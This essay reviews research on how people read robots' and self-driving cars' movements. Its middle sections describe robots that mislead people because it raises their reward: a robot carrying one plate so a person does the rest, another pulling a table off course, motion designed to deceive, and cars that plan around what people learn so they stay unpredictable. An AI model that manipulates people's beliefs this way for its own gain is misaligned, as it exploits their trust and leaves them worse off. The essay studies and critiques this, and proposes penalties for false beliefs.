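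P(yielding | stop) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

| | Human driver | Robot car |
|---|---|---|
| Stops while yielding, per 100 encounters | 45 | 45 |
| Stops while not yielding, per 100 encounters | 5 | 30 |
| Likelihood ratio of a stop | 9 | 1.5 |
| Probability that a stop means yielding | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A pedestrian who is used to human drivers still assumes that a stopped car is 90% likely to wait for them, but the real figure for this self-driving car is 60%. If it makes sense to step out only when the car is at least 80% likely to wait, this pedestrian will step out when they should stay on the kerb. Their reasoning is sound, but they underestimate how often this car stops without yielding.

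Engineers could fix this by making the car stop less often when it is not yielding to a pedestrian. Cutting those stops from 60% to 10% of the time would bring the probability that a stopped car is yielding from 0.6 back to 0.9. Making the car stop every time it yields would raise that probability only to about 0.63.

The example assumes that people don't switch to different expectations when they see that a car has no driver. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 61 people aged 18 to 27 watched videos of an approaching car while a camera tracked their eyes. They decided when to cross mainly based on the car's movement. Roof sensors and text identifying the car as automated took up more of their visual attention but had no significant effect on those decisions. However, the labelled cars moved exactly like the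 one with a human driver, so viewers had no reason to form different expectations.

### Seeing a message where there is none

In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) tested how 30 people interpreted an approaching driverless car. They used a University of Leeds simulator, a room where people can walk across a virtual street projected on the walls and floor. The car started at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, either 3 or 6 seconds away. It braked from the start, braked late or kept its speed. Participants watched part of the approach and then said whether the car was stopping for them or passing.

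People relied on the car's starting speed to judge whether it would stop, even though every starting speed appeared equally often with every kind of behaviour and so was no evidence of what the car would do. When the car kept to a steady 25 km/h from 6 seconds away, nearly 90% said at first that it was stopping for them, compared with 65% when it did so from 3 seconds away.

This inference is sensible in ordinary traffic, where drivers who give way have usually slowed down. It fails for a car that always drives slowly, for instance because its operator has set a cautious speed limit. The 90% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the car stopped in two thirds of the scenarios, which gave people reason to guess "stopping" when unsure. But that would apply equally to all three speeds, so it would not explain why people gave this answer less often for faster cars.

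The misreading was also less dangerous than it sounds. In a separate task, the same people could cross when they chose, and hardly anyone stepped in front of a car that kept its speed from 3 seconds away. When such a car started 6 seconds away, people crossed early in 32 of 60 trials at 25 km/h and in 37 of 60 at 55 km/h, although the faster car looked less likely to stop. Tian and colleagues suggest that people first check whether the gap is big enough and pay attention to the car's behaviour only if they are still waiting when it gets close. Wrongly thinking a car is yielding therefore matters most when the gap is short and the car is already near.

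People also read messages into a robot's technical faults. The Fetch robot that turned in circles was collecting cups from people in a research house. While its software searched for a path, the robot tilted its head up and down to move a camera, and if the search took more than 25 seconds, it rotated on the spot. Of the 38 participants, 31 saw at least one long pause or rotation. Some thought the robot was checking the room, others thought it was confused, and one wanted to go over and see if it was all right. "Confused" fairly describes a robot that cannot find a path, but nothing had made it more careful. Holthaus and colleagues suggest that people mistook a repair routine for an attempt to draw their attention to something nearby.

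Inverse planning helps explain such mistakes, because it means inferring a goal from a movement, and a failed path search is not a goal. Someone who doesn't consider that the robot may have a fault will settle on another explanation, however poorly it fits.

### Taking the wrong message from an informative action

Cozmo is a palm-sized toy robot with wheels, animated eyes and a small forklift in place of arms. In one routine, it invites a person to bump the forklift with their fist. If nobody does so in time, the robot's behaviour shows that it has stopped waiting. Holthaus and colleagues report that people misread this behaviour and thought the robot was sad for some reason other than the missed fist bump.

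The case comes from *Are You Sad, Cozmo?* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2020), a study of videos of families with the robot at home. Six families in Sweden kept a Cozmo for one to two weeks, according to the same researchers' *When a Robot Comes to Life* (2022). As roboticists usually recommend, Cozmo's designers deliberately gave it a behaviour that was based on human behaviour and whose meaning they thought was clear. But an expression of sadness doesn't show what caused it, so anyone who missed the invitation has to guess. Cozmo has no speech recognition, so asking it what is wrong does not help.

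The vagueness had some benefits. Pelikan and colleagues found that people regularly reconsidered what they had just done when the robot appeared sad, and compare the display to a rewind button. A family can therefore recover from a wrong guess by going back and trying something else. Pedestrians in front of a moving car have much less time to correct a wrong guess.

*Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (Schmidt, Terwilliger et al., 2019) compared expected vehicle movements with subversive ones. Twenty-two people stepped out of a virtual alley and decided whether to cross in front of a car, once for each of 15 programmed movements. In the versions meant to look like yielding, the car slowed from 20 to 3 km/h and kept rolling. In one subversive version, the car stayed still six metres away until the person looked at it or came close to the kerb,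 then lurched forward at up to 3 km/h and immediately braked.

People interpreted the lurch in two opposite ways. Some thought the car was reacting to them, and found it annoying or even thought it was trying to scare them. Others thought it had started moving because it had not noticed them, and had braked once it did. One person in this group reported high trust because the car "immediately braked when it saw me". In fact, the program started the lurch in response to the person's own glance or step, and the braking followed automatically, so the lurch was good evidence that the system had already detected the person.

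Participants trusted the subversive cars less than the yielding ones and found them more surprising, but most still crossed in front of them. The two groups of cars also differed in speed and distance, which may explain some of the difference in responses. The researchers had told people to act as if they were in a hurry, which probably made them more willing to cross.

### Missing a message

A car that starts braking far away gives pedestrians plenty of time to react, but the braking is hardest to see at that distance. In the virtual-reality experiment, Schmidt and colleagues asked people whether each car had been speeding up, slowing down or keeping a constant speed. Most answered correctly for slow, nearby cars. At higher speeds and greater distances, most said "constant speed" whatever the car was doing.

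Geometry explains part of this. Pedestrians see a car's approach mainly as growth in its apparent size. A car of width w at distance D fills an angle of about w/D, and if it approaches at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about

wv/D².

When a car 1.8 metres wide approaches at 10 metres per second, the angle it takes up in an observer's view grows by about 10 degrees per second at a distance of 10 metres, but by only 0.3 degrees per second at 60 metres. If the car then slows by a tenth, the growth rate falls by 1 degree per second at 10 metres and by 0.03 degrees per second at 60 metres.

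In the Leeds simulator, people were worse at recognising that a car was yielding when it braked late, even though it braked more sharply. A car that started at 25 km/h from 6 seconds away braked at 0.62 metres per second squared if it began at once, and at 1.55 if it first kept its speed for 3.4 seconds. People were still worse at recognising late braking after the researchers took account of how strong the visual evidence was. In the crossing task, they tended to wait until a late-braking car had stopped completely, while more people set off before an early-braking car had stopped.

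In *Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020), 37 people in South Korea used virtual reality to cross in front of driverless cars that yielded quickly, slowly or not at all. In interviews, they described a similar uncertainty, saying they needed longer to work out whether a car was giving way when it stopped slowly. The measured times are weaker evidence, because crossing in front of a medium-sized car took an average of 9.0 seconds when it yielded quickly and 9.1 when it yielded slowly, and individual times varied by several seconds.

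This can be reconciled with the Leeds result, where the early braking that people recognised best was also the gentlest, if what matters is how soon the outcome becomes clear. Gentle braking that starts early enough can make it obvious that a car will stop, even when the car is still some distance away. But if a car is still rolling when it gets close, people cannot tell whether it will stop.

People can also miss a message because they have ruled it out in advance. Schmidt and colleagues programmed one car to creep forward and then accelerate when the person was in its lane and looking away. Another copied the person's movements after a short delay, so it always got in the way. Fewer people thought these cars were reacting to them than thought the lurching cars were, although the program was tracking them in both cases. Some attributed the car's behaviour to carelessness and did not consider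 that it might be hostile.

Bayes' rule shows how strongly an assumption that hostile cars are rare can outweigh evidence. If someone thinks that one car in a thousand is hostile, and then sees a movement that is 100 times as likely from a hostile car, the probability that this car is hostile rises to only about 9%. If they started at zero, it would stay at zero whatever the car did. Such a low starting point is reasonable on ordinary streets, but it would become a weakness if a car's reward function favoured misleading people.

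### Driverless cars in real traffic

In experiments, researchers know why the car moved as it did, but on real streets they usually have to work from video. For their 2023 paper "The Halting Problem", Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, and two colleagues analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, most of it filmed by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars.

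The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a video of a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. As a driverless car approaches and slows, the two adults wave it on. It stops next to them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family begins to cross, the car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

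If a human had been driving, the family's interpretation would almost certainly have been right. A driver who stops despite a wave and then waits for 11 seconds is insisting that the pedestrians go first, and the longer the wait, the more likely this is. The family's wave also had no visible effect on the car, so communication failed in both directions. The video does not show why the software stopped the car or why it started again.

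Brown wrote in The Conversation in January 2024 that self-driving cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they meet an apparent problem. In the Bayes example, this tendency raises the share of misleading stops from one in ten to four in ten. A company may see each of these stops as cautious, but together they make all its cars' stops less informative, including those made for pedestrians.

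In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes filming self-driving cars at four-way intersections in the United States. The cars stop and take a long time to start again. Sometimes one sets off at the same moment as another car and stops again, which leaves human drivers unsure whether the self-driving car is going. Drivers can also easily misread the delay, because a human driver who waits that long is probably letting someone else go first.

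Hannah Pelikan, who also worked on the Cozmo study, filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same project. Pelikan says that sudden halts frustrate and confuse other road users, even when stopping is the safest choice from a technical point of view, and that people in traffic cannot pause the interaction. Pelikan argues that if someone makes room for a bus, the bus should take the opportunity quickly.

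Other robots halt in the same way. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews earlier observations of robots in public places and notes that bystanders often have to clear a path for the robot and adapt to its movements. This makes misreadings hard to count, because a company may record that a robot completed its trip but not that three people had to guess what it was doing. The videos show that these misunderstandings happen, and how, but they don't show how often, because people are more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one.

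### Whether experience corrects the mistakes

These may be beginners' errors that will disappear as people get used to the machines, and people correct some of them very quickly. As the steady car in the Leeds simulator came closer, fewer and fewer people thought it was stopping. One of the Korean participants became more careful after a single virtual collision early in the experiment.

Learning what a particular robot's movements mean is hard. In a crossing experiment by Che and colleagues, people first did practice trials in which the researchers revealed the robot's intention, information that pedestrians on a street don't get. Even so, when the robot meant to go first and communicated only through motion, people misjudged it about half the time.

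People who misread a robot's actions may get misleading feedback. Suppose a self-driving car stops for a plastic bag, and a pedestrian takes this as an invitation to cross and steps out. The car now detects a person in its path and stays where it is. The pedestrian's guess seems correct, so they will be more confident next time. The car's safety system therefore keeps the pedestrian from noticing the mistake, except on the rare occasions when it reacts late. Someone who waits on the kerb and sees the car drive off learns that the stop was not meant for them, but cautious people need this lesson less than those who step out.

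A simple model gives an idea of how long learning might take even with perfect feedback. Suppose a pedestrian keeps a running count of stops and of how many turned out to mean yielding:

estimate = (earlier yields + new yields) / (earlier stops + new stops).

If people's experience with human drivers counts as 100 stops, 90 of them yields, and robot cars yield at 60% of their stops, people's estimate of how often a robot car's stop means it is yielding will be (90 + 60)/200 = 0.75 after 100 robot stops. After 200, it will still be 0.70. If they instead keep a separate count for robot cars, in which their experience with human drivers counts as only 10 stops, 9 of them yields, they reach 0.70 after 20 robot stops. People can therefore learn much faster if they treat robot cars as a different kind of driver, but the eye-tracking study suggests that a label on the car may not be enough to make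 them do this. If each company's cars behave differently, people would need a separate count for each company.

A software update can make what people have learned from a robot's actions out of date. Suppose a fleet's cars have been yielding in 90% of their stops, and a regular pedestrian has seen 100 of those stops. An update then makes the cars stop more often for unclear objects, and the figure drops to 60%. The pedestrian needs to see another 100 stops before their estimate falls to 75%, while a newcomer who had seen only 10 stops before the update needs just 10 more. The regular pedestrian adapts more slowly because they have more evidence from the old software, and the cars look the same after the update.

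An update in the other direction is less dangerous. If the cars stop halting unnecessarily, people who learned to distrust them will hesitate even when a car is waiting for them, which wastes time but rarely hurts anyone. People may adjust faster than the model predicts, since one fright can outweigh many uneventful crossings. None of these vehicle experiments measured how long people take to adjust after a familiar car's behaviour changes.

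One participant felt able to predict a Fetch robot's movements after two rounds of collecting cups. In the third round, the robot paused for longer because its software was having trouble finding a path. The participant found it less predictable, but decided that it was scanning the room more thoroughly and working more safely.

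## Actions that mislead because the optimizer gains from it

An optimizing agent can leave people with a false belief because that belief raises its score, even if its reward function has no term for deception. The Fetch robot that turned in circles, by contrast, gained nothing when people thought it was being careful. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied how a robot comes to mislead a person for its own gain when the person infers its objective from its actions.

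In the main example, a person asks a robot to fetch two plates, and it comes back with one. The person assumes that the robot acts efficiently, concludes that carrying two plates is hard for it, and fetches the other plate. The robot could easily have carried both, but it brought one because its model of human behavior predicted that the person would then fetch the other.

### Four models of an uncertain person

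The robot knows both its own objective and the person's, but the person knows only their own and how common each possible robot objective is. The robot's best action then depends on the assumptions in its model of the person.

| Model of the person | What the robot assumes about the person |
|---|---|
| Informed | Already knows the robot's objective |
| Teachable at will | Will believe any objective that the robot chooses to convey |
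| Rational | Is unsure of the objective, but knows that the robot takes this uncertainty into account when it acts |
| Trusting | Is unsure of the objective, and assumes that the robot acts as if people already knew it |

The trusting person uses Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong probabilities. They estimate how likely each kind of robot is to take an action when it is just doing its job, and overlook that the robot may have chosen the action to change their mind. Losey and Sadigh propose this model because real people are not fully rational. The model also makes planning easier, because the robot can treat the person's belief as a part of the world's state that its actions can change.

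### One plate instead of two

The plate game has two rounds. In each round, either the robot or the person can carry up to two plates, but not both. Carrying u plates subtracts 0.2u² points from the robot's score or 0.25u² points from the person's. At the end, each gets one point for every plate on the table, no matter who carried it.

For a robot with effort cost θ, carrying a second plate in the same round adds one point and 3θ of effort. A robot that is not trying to influence anyone therefore carries two plates if θ is below 1/3, one if θ is between 1/3 and 1, and none if θ is above 1. This robot's θ is 0.2, so it would carry two. The game has other equilibria, but Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the carrying when both parties' effort costs are below 1/3 and both know it.

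| Robot's plan | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry two plates each round | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 | 4 |
| Carry one plate and stop | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 |

With a trusting person, the robot gains 0.4 by carrying one plate and stopping. The person loses 2, and the table ends up with one fewer plate. If the person would believe anything, the robot would do even better by carrying nothing. The person would then carry all four plates, and the robot would score 4 and the person 2.

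If we hold the person's reaction fixed, the robot goes back to carrying two plates, so the planner chose to carry one for its effect on the person. The person's response suits robots that simply do their jobs, whose effort is an honest cue. Carrying one plate exploits this cue and is therefore one-sided influence.

A rational person would ask which robots have a reason to carry one plate and stop. Carrying two plates twice earns a robot 4 − 8θ, while carrying one and stopping earns 3 − θ if the person takes over. Stopping earns more when θ is above 1/7. After seeing the robot carry one plate, a rational person concludes that θ is between 1/7 and 1, while a trusting person concludes that it is between 1/3 and 1.

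Whether the rational person then takes over depends on their prior. If they initially consider every cost from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, their average estimate is 4/7, halfway between 1/7 and 1. The trusting person's estimate is 2/3. Both estimates are well above 1/3, so both people carry the remaining plates.

Losey and Sadigh also tried a Boltzmann prior, which makes low costs much more common, with probability proportional to exp(−θ/0.1). Most robots with costs between 1/7 and 1 then have costs close to 1/7, and the average is only about 0.24. Carrying one plate doesn't convince the rational person that the robot finds carrying hard, so they wait. The robot would then have to carry two plates in the second round, for a total of 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.0, so it does better by carrying two from the start. The trusting person still rules out every cost below 1/3, including the true one, raises their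 estimate to 0.43, and carries the plates.

The rational person with the uniform prior overestimates how hard carrying is for this robot, because it acts the same way as robots that find carrying harder. Their estimate of 4/7 is still the correct average for all the robots that would carry one plate. The trusting person's estimate is too high even as an average for those robots.

### Pulling a table away from its goal

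Losey and Sadigh next simulated a person and a robot pushing a table along a line toward a goal. Each lost points for the table's final distance from the goal and for their own effort. The simulated person estimated how heavily effort counted against the robot's score, and adjusted that estimate when the robot pushed differently than expected.

A robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person's estimate rose, and they took over more of the work. Robots that assumed an informed or a teachable person always pushed toward the goal. The robot that pulled away used more total effort than either of the others, but the table ended up closer to the goal, and both the robot and the person did better on their own objectives.

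The robot's reward had no term for communication or for getting the person to push, so the pull is a clearer case of emergence than the car's reversing. The car's engineers had rewarded it when the driver went first.

It is less clear that the pull deceived anyone. The simulated person's only belief about the robot was an estimate of its effort cost, which started between 0.05 and 0.15, while the true value averaged 5. Raising the estimate at first brought it closer to the truth, although Losey and Sadigh describe the person as misled into thinking that the robot was uninterested in the goal. Correcting such a large error may partly explain why both sides benefited, unlike in the plate game.

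The strategy also depends on the person learning. When simulated people did not update their estimates, the robot that pulled the table away could do worse than the other two. Robots that assumed faster learning pulled less, so they lost less when that assumption was wrong. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot start by assuming that people learn quickly.

### The pendulum study

Ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 then used a keyboard to move a simulated cart and keep a pendulum balanced on top of it. A virtual robot pushed the same cart. In five trials, the robot always pushed to keep the pendulum upright, while in the other five it began by pushing the pendulum off balance.

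Losey and Sadigh wrote the second strategy by hand, as a simple rule inspired by the trusting model. The study therefore tests how people react to this kind of behaviour, but it isn't evidence that an optimizer would discover it.

| | Robot always helps | Robot unbalances the pendulum first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I understood the robot's objective (1 to 7) | 5.45 | 5.05 |
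| I adapted to the robot (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 5.1 |

People controlled the cart for more of the time when the robot unbalanced the pendulum, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the two versions.

Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people about its objective and so got them more involved. However, a pendulum that keeps tipping over needs more correction whatever people believe about the robot. Comparing the robot's actions with equally strong pushes that people knew were random would help separate the two effects. People who thought the robot's objective differed from their own were also partly right, because Losey and Sadigh describe that objective as including getting the person to do more of the balancing.

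### Motion designed to deceive

In these examples, the agent misleads the person because doing so raises its score. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) made deception the objective. They reversed the calculation for legible motion, so that the robot minimizes the probability an observer assigns to its true goal, summed over the whole movement. A robot hand reaching for the bottle on the right then swings toward the one on the left and changes course late.

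The longer journal version, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), also covers how people design such movements. Six volunteers drew deceptive paths for a dot with two or more possible goals. About two thirds of the paths exaggerated the movement toward a wrong goal. Others alternated between goals or stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. Exaggeration fooled viewers best in a later test, because it makes them confident in the wrong goal instead of unsure.

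Twelve people then played a game in which they had to grab the bottle that a robot was reaching for. After the robot deceived them, they rated it as a better opponent but trusted it less. Only seven thought the deception was intentional. Three of the others gave a mechanical explanation, such as the robot needing to stretch out its arm. If they had met such a robot outside a game, they might never have suspected it of deception.

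Engineers can easily prohibit this kind of objective because it appears explicitly in the code. But such a ban would not have stopped the plate robot, whose reward covers only plates and effort. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot can also use the same formula, which calculates how deceptive a movement is, to check for accidental deception.

### When a false belief might help

In rehabilitation, patients often let a robot do too much of the work, so Losey and Sadigh suggest using robots that model people as trusting. A patient who exercises harder because the robot seems unwilling to help may benefit.

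Rehabilitation researchers have tested a related deception that misleads patients about their own effort instead of the robot's objective. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004), in *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*, distorted what people saw on a screen by an amount based on the smallest difference they could detect. Elderly participants increased their force by 72.5%, and one person with a motor impairment by 97.7%. Brewer (2006), in *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment*, used the technique with three people who had long-term impairments from a stroke or brain injury. All three exceeded the performance predicted by their initial assessments and had better function afterwards. Three patients are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from the distortion and how much from the exercise.

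The objection is that patients act on a false belief that someone else chose for them. Even a large benefit does not remove this objection, because a patient might have refused if asked. The false belief can also do harm outside the exercise, since someone who has learned that a robot will not support them may not rely on it when it would prevent a fall.

Deception also has to work better than an honest alternative, and the simplest alternative is for the robot to help less and tell the patient so. The pendulum study did not test this, so it gives no reason to think people need a false belief to become more involved. The case for Brewer's distortion is stronger, because people who knew how much force they were using might stop at what they believed was their limit.

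Consent can partly answer the objection. A patient can agree that the screen will sometimes understate their force, without knowing when. The patient is then much like the rational person in the plate game, who knows that some robots hold back but can't tell whether this one does. Experiments would need to test whether the distortion still works after such a warning.

European law treats consent in a similar way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits manipulative and deceptive AI techniques that do significant harm, to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page adds that the prohibitions should not affect lawful medical practices such as physical rehabilitation, if these follow medical standards, "for example explicit consent". The plate robot would probably fall outside the prohibitions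 too, but because carrying two extra plates does little harm.

People may also enjoy a deception and still trust the robot less. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that imitates the street vendors who repeatedly snatch an ice cream cone away before handing it over. Each of 91 people took a cone from the robot twice, once with tricks and once without. They found the handovers with tricks more enjoyable and engaging, but rated the robot as less reliable, transparent, benevolent and safe. Doubling or halving the length of the tricks made no significant difference to the ratings. People also felt less competent when the robot tricked them, which would be a serious drawback for a patient who is already losing confidence.

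### When misleading is too expensive

In the plate game, a robot has to leave some plates in the kitchen to mislead the person. Robots with effort costs below 1/7 therefore carry two plates each round, even with a trusting person, because they would lose more from the plates left behind than they would gain from the effort saved.

Raising the value of the task also removes the robot's reason to mislead. If each plate were worth 1.5 points instead of 1, the robot with a cost of 0.2 would do better by carrying two plates each round (6 − 1.6 = 4.4) than by carrying one and stopping (4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3).

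Designers can't count on this, because a better optimizer may find a way to create the same impression while giving up less. For instance, if people took slowness as a sign of strain, a robot could mislead the person by moving slowly while carrying its first plate, and would give up almost nothing by doing so.

### What people learn from repetition

Deception tends to become less effective when people can see how each encounter ends. In another experiment by Dragan and colleagues, 51 people guessed a moving dot's goal in six rounds and saw the true goal after each one. Exaggerating toward the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round but was much less successful by the last. If there are only two goals and a robot always misleads people about which one it is heading for, they can guess correctly by choosing the opposite of the one it seems to indicate.

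Deception kept working for longer when it was mixed with honesty. After deceiving people in the first round, the dot switched at random between misleading and legible movements, each with a probability of one half. Over the six rounds, this caused more wrong guesses than either constant exaggeration or constant ambiguity, because the legible movements kept people believing the misleading ones.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports that robot cars also lose influence over time. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator each met a robot car 36 times. The car used the same leader-follower method as the Berkeley planner, with a reward for slowing the human down. People yielded at first, but by the end those online passed the car more often and those in the simulator got further along the road.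 The simulator group had practised driving alone until they reached expert-level scores, so better driving skill probably doesn't fully explain the change.

Sagheb and colleagues then designed robots that keep their influence by modelling how people adapt. One was a drone that repeatedly crossed paths with a person walking across a room. Its score included a bonus for the person's uncertainty about its reward function, measured as the entropy of their belief, whereas the stick-carrying robot gained by reducing that uncertainty. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close.

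Eleven people crossed paths with the unpredictable drone 25 times and with a standard leader-follower drone 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent less time backing up to let them pass. Some of that difference may be due to the encounters in which it gave way later, regardless of what people believed about its aims.

The driving experiment is stronger evidence. Twenty people met three kinds of robot car 60 times each. The standard car lost its influence over drivers, as did a version with random noise added to its controls. At the end, a car that planned for how drivers would adapt was still slowing them down or crossing first, and drivers found it the hardest to predict. Repeated encounters therefore protect people from a robot that keeps using the same trick, but not necessarily from one that plans for what they will learn.

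The researchers present this as a way to regulate influence, for example to keep an aggressive driver at a safe speed. But their definition of influence requires only that the person's behaviour changes and that the robot's reward rises. A car could use the same method to get its passengers home sooner while leaving everyone else worse off.

### When both sides want the same thing

A robot with the same reward function as the person has no reason to exploit them. The plate robot would stop misleading people if it maximized the sum of both scores, since carrying two plates each round gives a total of 6.4, compared with 4.8 for carrying one and stopping.

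A person can end up with a false belief about a robot even when the two share a goal. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, describe a person and a robot who work together to reach either a near block worth 1 or a far block worth 2. One kind of robot can help to reach either block, while the other can move only toward the near one. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is the capable kind. Aiming for the far block is therefore worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the near block's 1, so the person starts toward the near one. Because the person learns gradually and the task lasts only five steps, even a capable robot does best by moving toward the near block too. By the end, the person is certain that the robot is the limited kind, even when it is the capable kind.

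The researchers compared robots that withheld information in this way with robots that got a bonus for revealing what they could do. Thirteen people built block towers with a robot arm and earned more points when they and the robot chose the same block. They identified the robot's type 75% of the time when it revealed information and 48% of the time when it did not, about as good as guessing. Yet they scored higher with the uninformative robot, perhaps because it behaved the same way whatever its type. Thirty people who shared control of a simulated car also scored higher overall with the uninformative version. Neither group clearly preferred either version.

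In simulations, robots benefited from revealing information more often when the task was longer or people learned faster. A robot that works with someone for months therefore has more reason to be informative than one that meets them once.

### Penalizing false beliefs

Engineers can also change the reward function. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a simulated robot made recommendations to a person whose trust in it could rise or fall. With the original reward, the robot sometimes manipulated the person by seeking low trust. Adding a reward for high trust removed this behaviour. But a trusted robot is not necessarily accurate, and the plate robot succeeds because the person trusts it. A reward for trust could also encourage a robot to hide its mistakes.

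A more direct approach is to penalize errors in the person's belief. Suppose the plate robot loses λ times the difference between its true effort cost and the person's final estimate. With a trusting person and the uniform prior, carrying one plate and stopping leaves an estimate of 2/3, an error of 0.467. Carrying two plates each round leaves an estimate of 1/6, an error of 0.033. The robot's scores are then

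2.8 − 0.467λ for misleading the person, and

2.4 − 0.033λ for carrying two plates each round.

The second is higher when λ is above about 0.92.

The courtesy term that Sun and colleagues gave their cars instead penalizes reducing the other person's reward. It would also deter the plate robot, which makes the person 2 points worse off, but not a robot that misled a patient for the patient's own good. A courtesy term is therefore enough for engineers who object only to the damage, but preventing false beliefs as such requires a penalty on beliefs.

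With a penalty for false beliefs, a robot may also have to spend time correcting mistakes that don't matter. And if its model of people wrongly predicts that they will recognize a deceptive action, the robot won't be penalized for that action. The 2016 Berkeley planner could not have used such a penalty, because its modelled driver could not be wrong about the car's plan. For an agent like that, engineers would have to ask people what they thought it was trying to do, as Losey and Sadigh did in the pendulum study.

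## Conventions that agents form in training

Developers often train agents with other agents instead of with people, because simulated practice is cheap and nobody gets hurt. Agents that train together can come to rely on each other's movements as signals, much as experienced teammates do. These signals may work very well within the group, but people who meet the agents later have had no chance to learn them.

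### Pursuers that learn to watch each other

Grupen and colleagues studied implicit signals using a chase game in which three pursuers try to catch an evader. Each pursuer always moves at full speed and chooses only its heading. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers and, where possible, through the widest gap between them. The pursuers receive a reward of 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every step without one, with no reward for communicating.

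Pursuers that are slower than the evader and start out moving at random almost never catch it, so they have no success to learn from. The researchers therefore made the pursuers 20% faster than the evader at first and gradually slowed them down. Early in training, the researchers also sent each pursuer straight at the evader so that the pursuers would experience captures. Leaving out either step prevented the pursuers from learning. With both steps, the pursuers learned to catch an evader twice as fast as themselves.

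To measure how much the pursuers influenced each other, the researchers calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's move, a, and a teammate's next move, b:

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

Suppose one pursuer turns left or right equally often, and its teammate then turns the opposite way 80% of the time. Seeing the first turn reduces the uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the teammate ignored the first pursuer, the mutual information would be zero. The trained pursuers averaged 0.375 bits per step, and the strategies the researchers compared them with reached at most 0.15.

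This measure can be misleading, because two pursuers that react to the same evader may move in related ways without watching each other. Even pursuers programmed to ignore their teammates scored slightly higher at low speeds, an effect Grupen and colleagues call "phantom coordination". Pursuers trained without seeing their teammates provide better evidence. They settled into fixed roles, each always closing in from the same side, and failed once their speed fell to 80% of the evader's. Pursuers that could see each other also had preferred sides but adjusted them during the chase.

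The experiment therefore shows that the pursuers used each other's positions, but not that they chose those positions to inform each other. A pursuer that swings left to block an escape gives its teammates a useful cue even if it would have swung left without them watching. Training could also have favoured a wider swing because teammates responded well to it, which would make the swing a signal. To find out, researchers could retrain one pursuer with teammates that cannot see it and check whether its path changes.

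Either way, the roles are partly arbitrary. Any pursuer can cover the left, as long as the others cover the remaining sides. In a team of pursuers that trained in different groups, two might both cover the left.

### Road rules that nobody wrote

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) asked whether simulated cars would develop traffic rules on their own. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky driving and delay. All the cars used the same neural network, and in all but one experiment they could communicate only through movements that other cars observed.

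Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. The researchers deleted a random share of these measurements at every step to imitate poor visibility. The cars could also detect the state of a traffic light as 0, 0.5 or 1, with no indication of which number meant stop.

The researchers report seven behaviours that resemble human road rules:

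| Behaviour | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic lights | Stopped for one light state and went for another |
| Keeping to lanes | Formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road |
| Right of way | Left an intersection in order of arrival about 85% of the time |
| Signaling a turn | Used a one-bit message to tell the car behind where they were heading |
| Fast lanes | Sorted themselves by speed on a highway |
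| Safe following distance | Kept enough room to brake about 98% of the time |
| Care at crosswalks | Mostly stayed far enough from pedestrians to stop |

Traffic density and poor perception both encouraged these rules. A car alone at an intersection had no reason to obey the light, and violations became less common as traffic increased. When there were few cars, they circulated as if at a roundabout, while denser traffic formed lanes. Cars also kept to lanes more consistently when they lost 25% or 50% of their lidar measurements, although at 75% they learned poorly. A car that can see the others clearly can steer around each one, so it has less use for a rule that predicts where they will be.

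The details of the rules could easily have been different. For each trained network, the researchers had to watch the cars to learn which number they treated as red. On the highway, the faster cars kept to the right, as is customary in Britain, rather than to the left, as in the United States. Either side works as long as all the cars follow the same rule, and these cars did because they shared a network.

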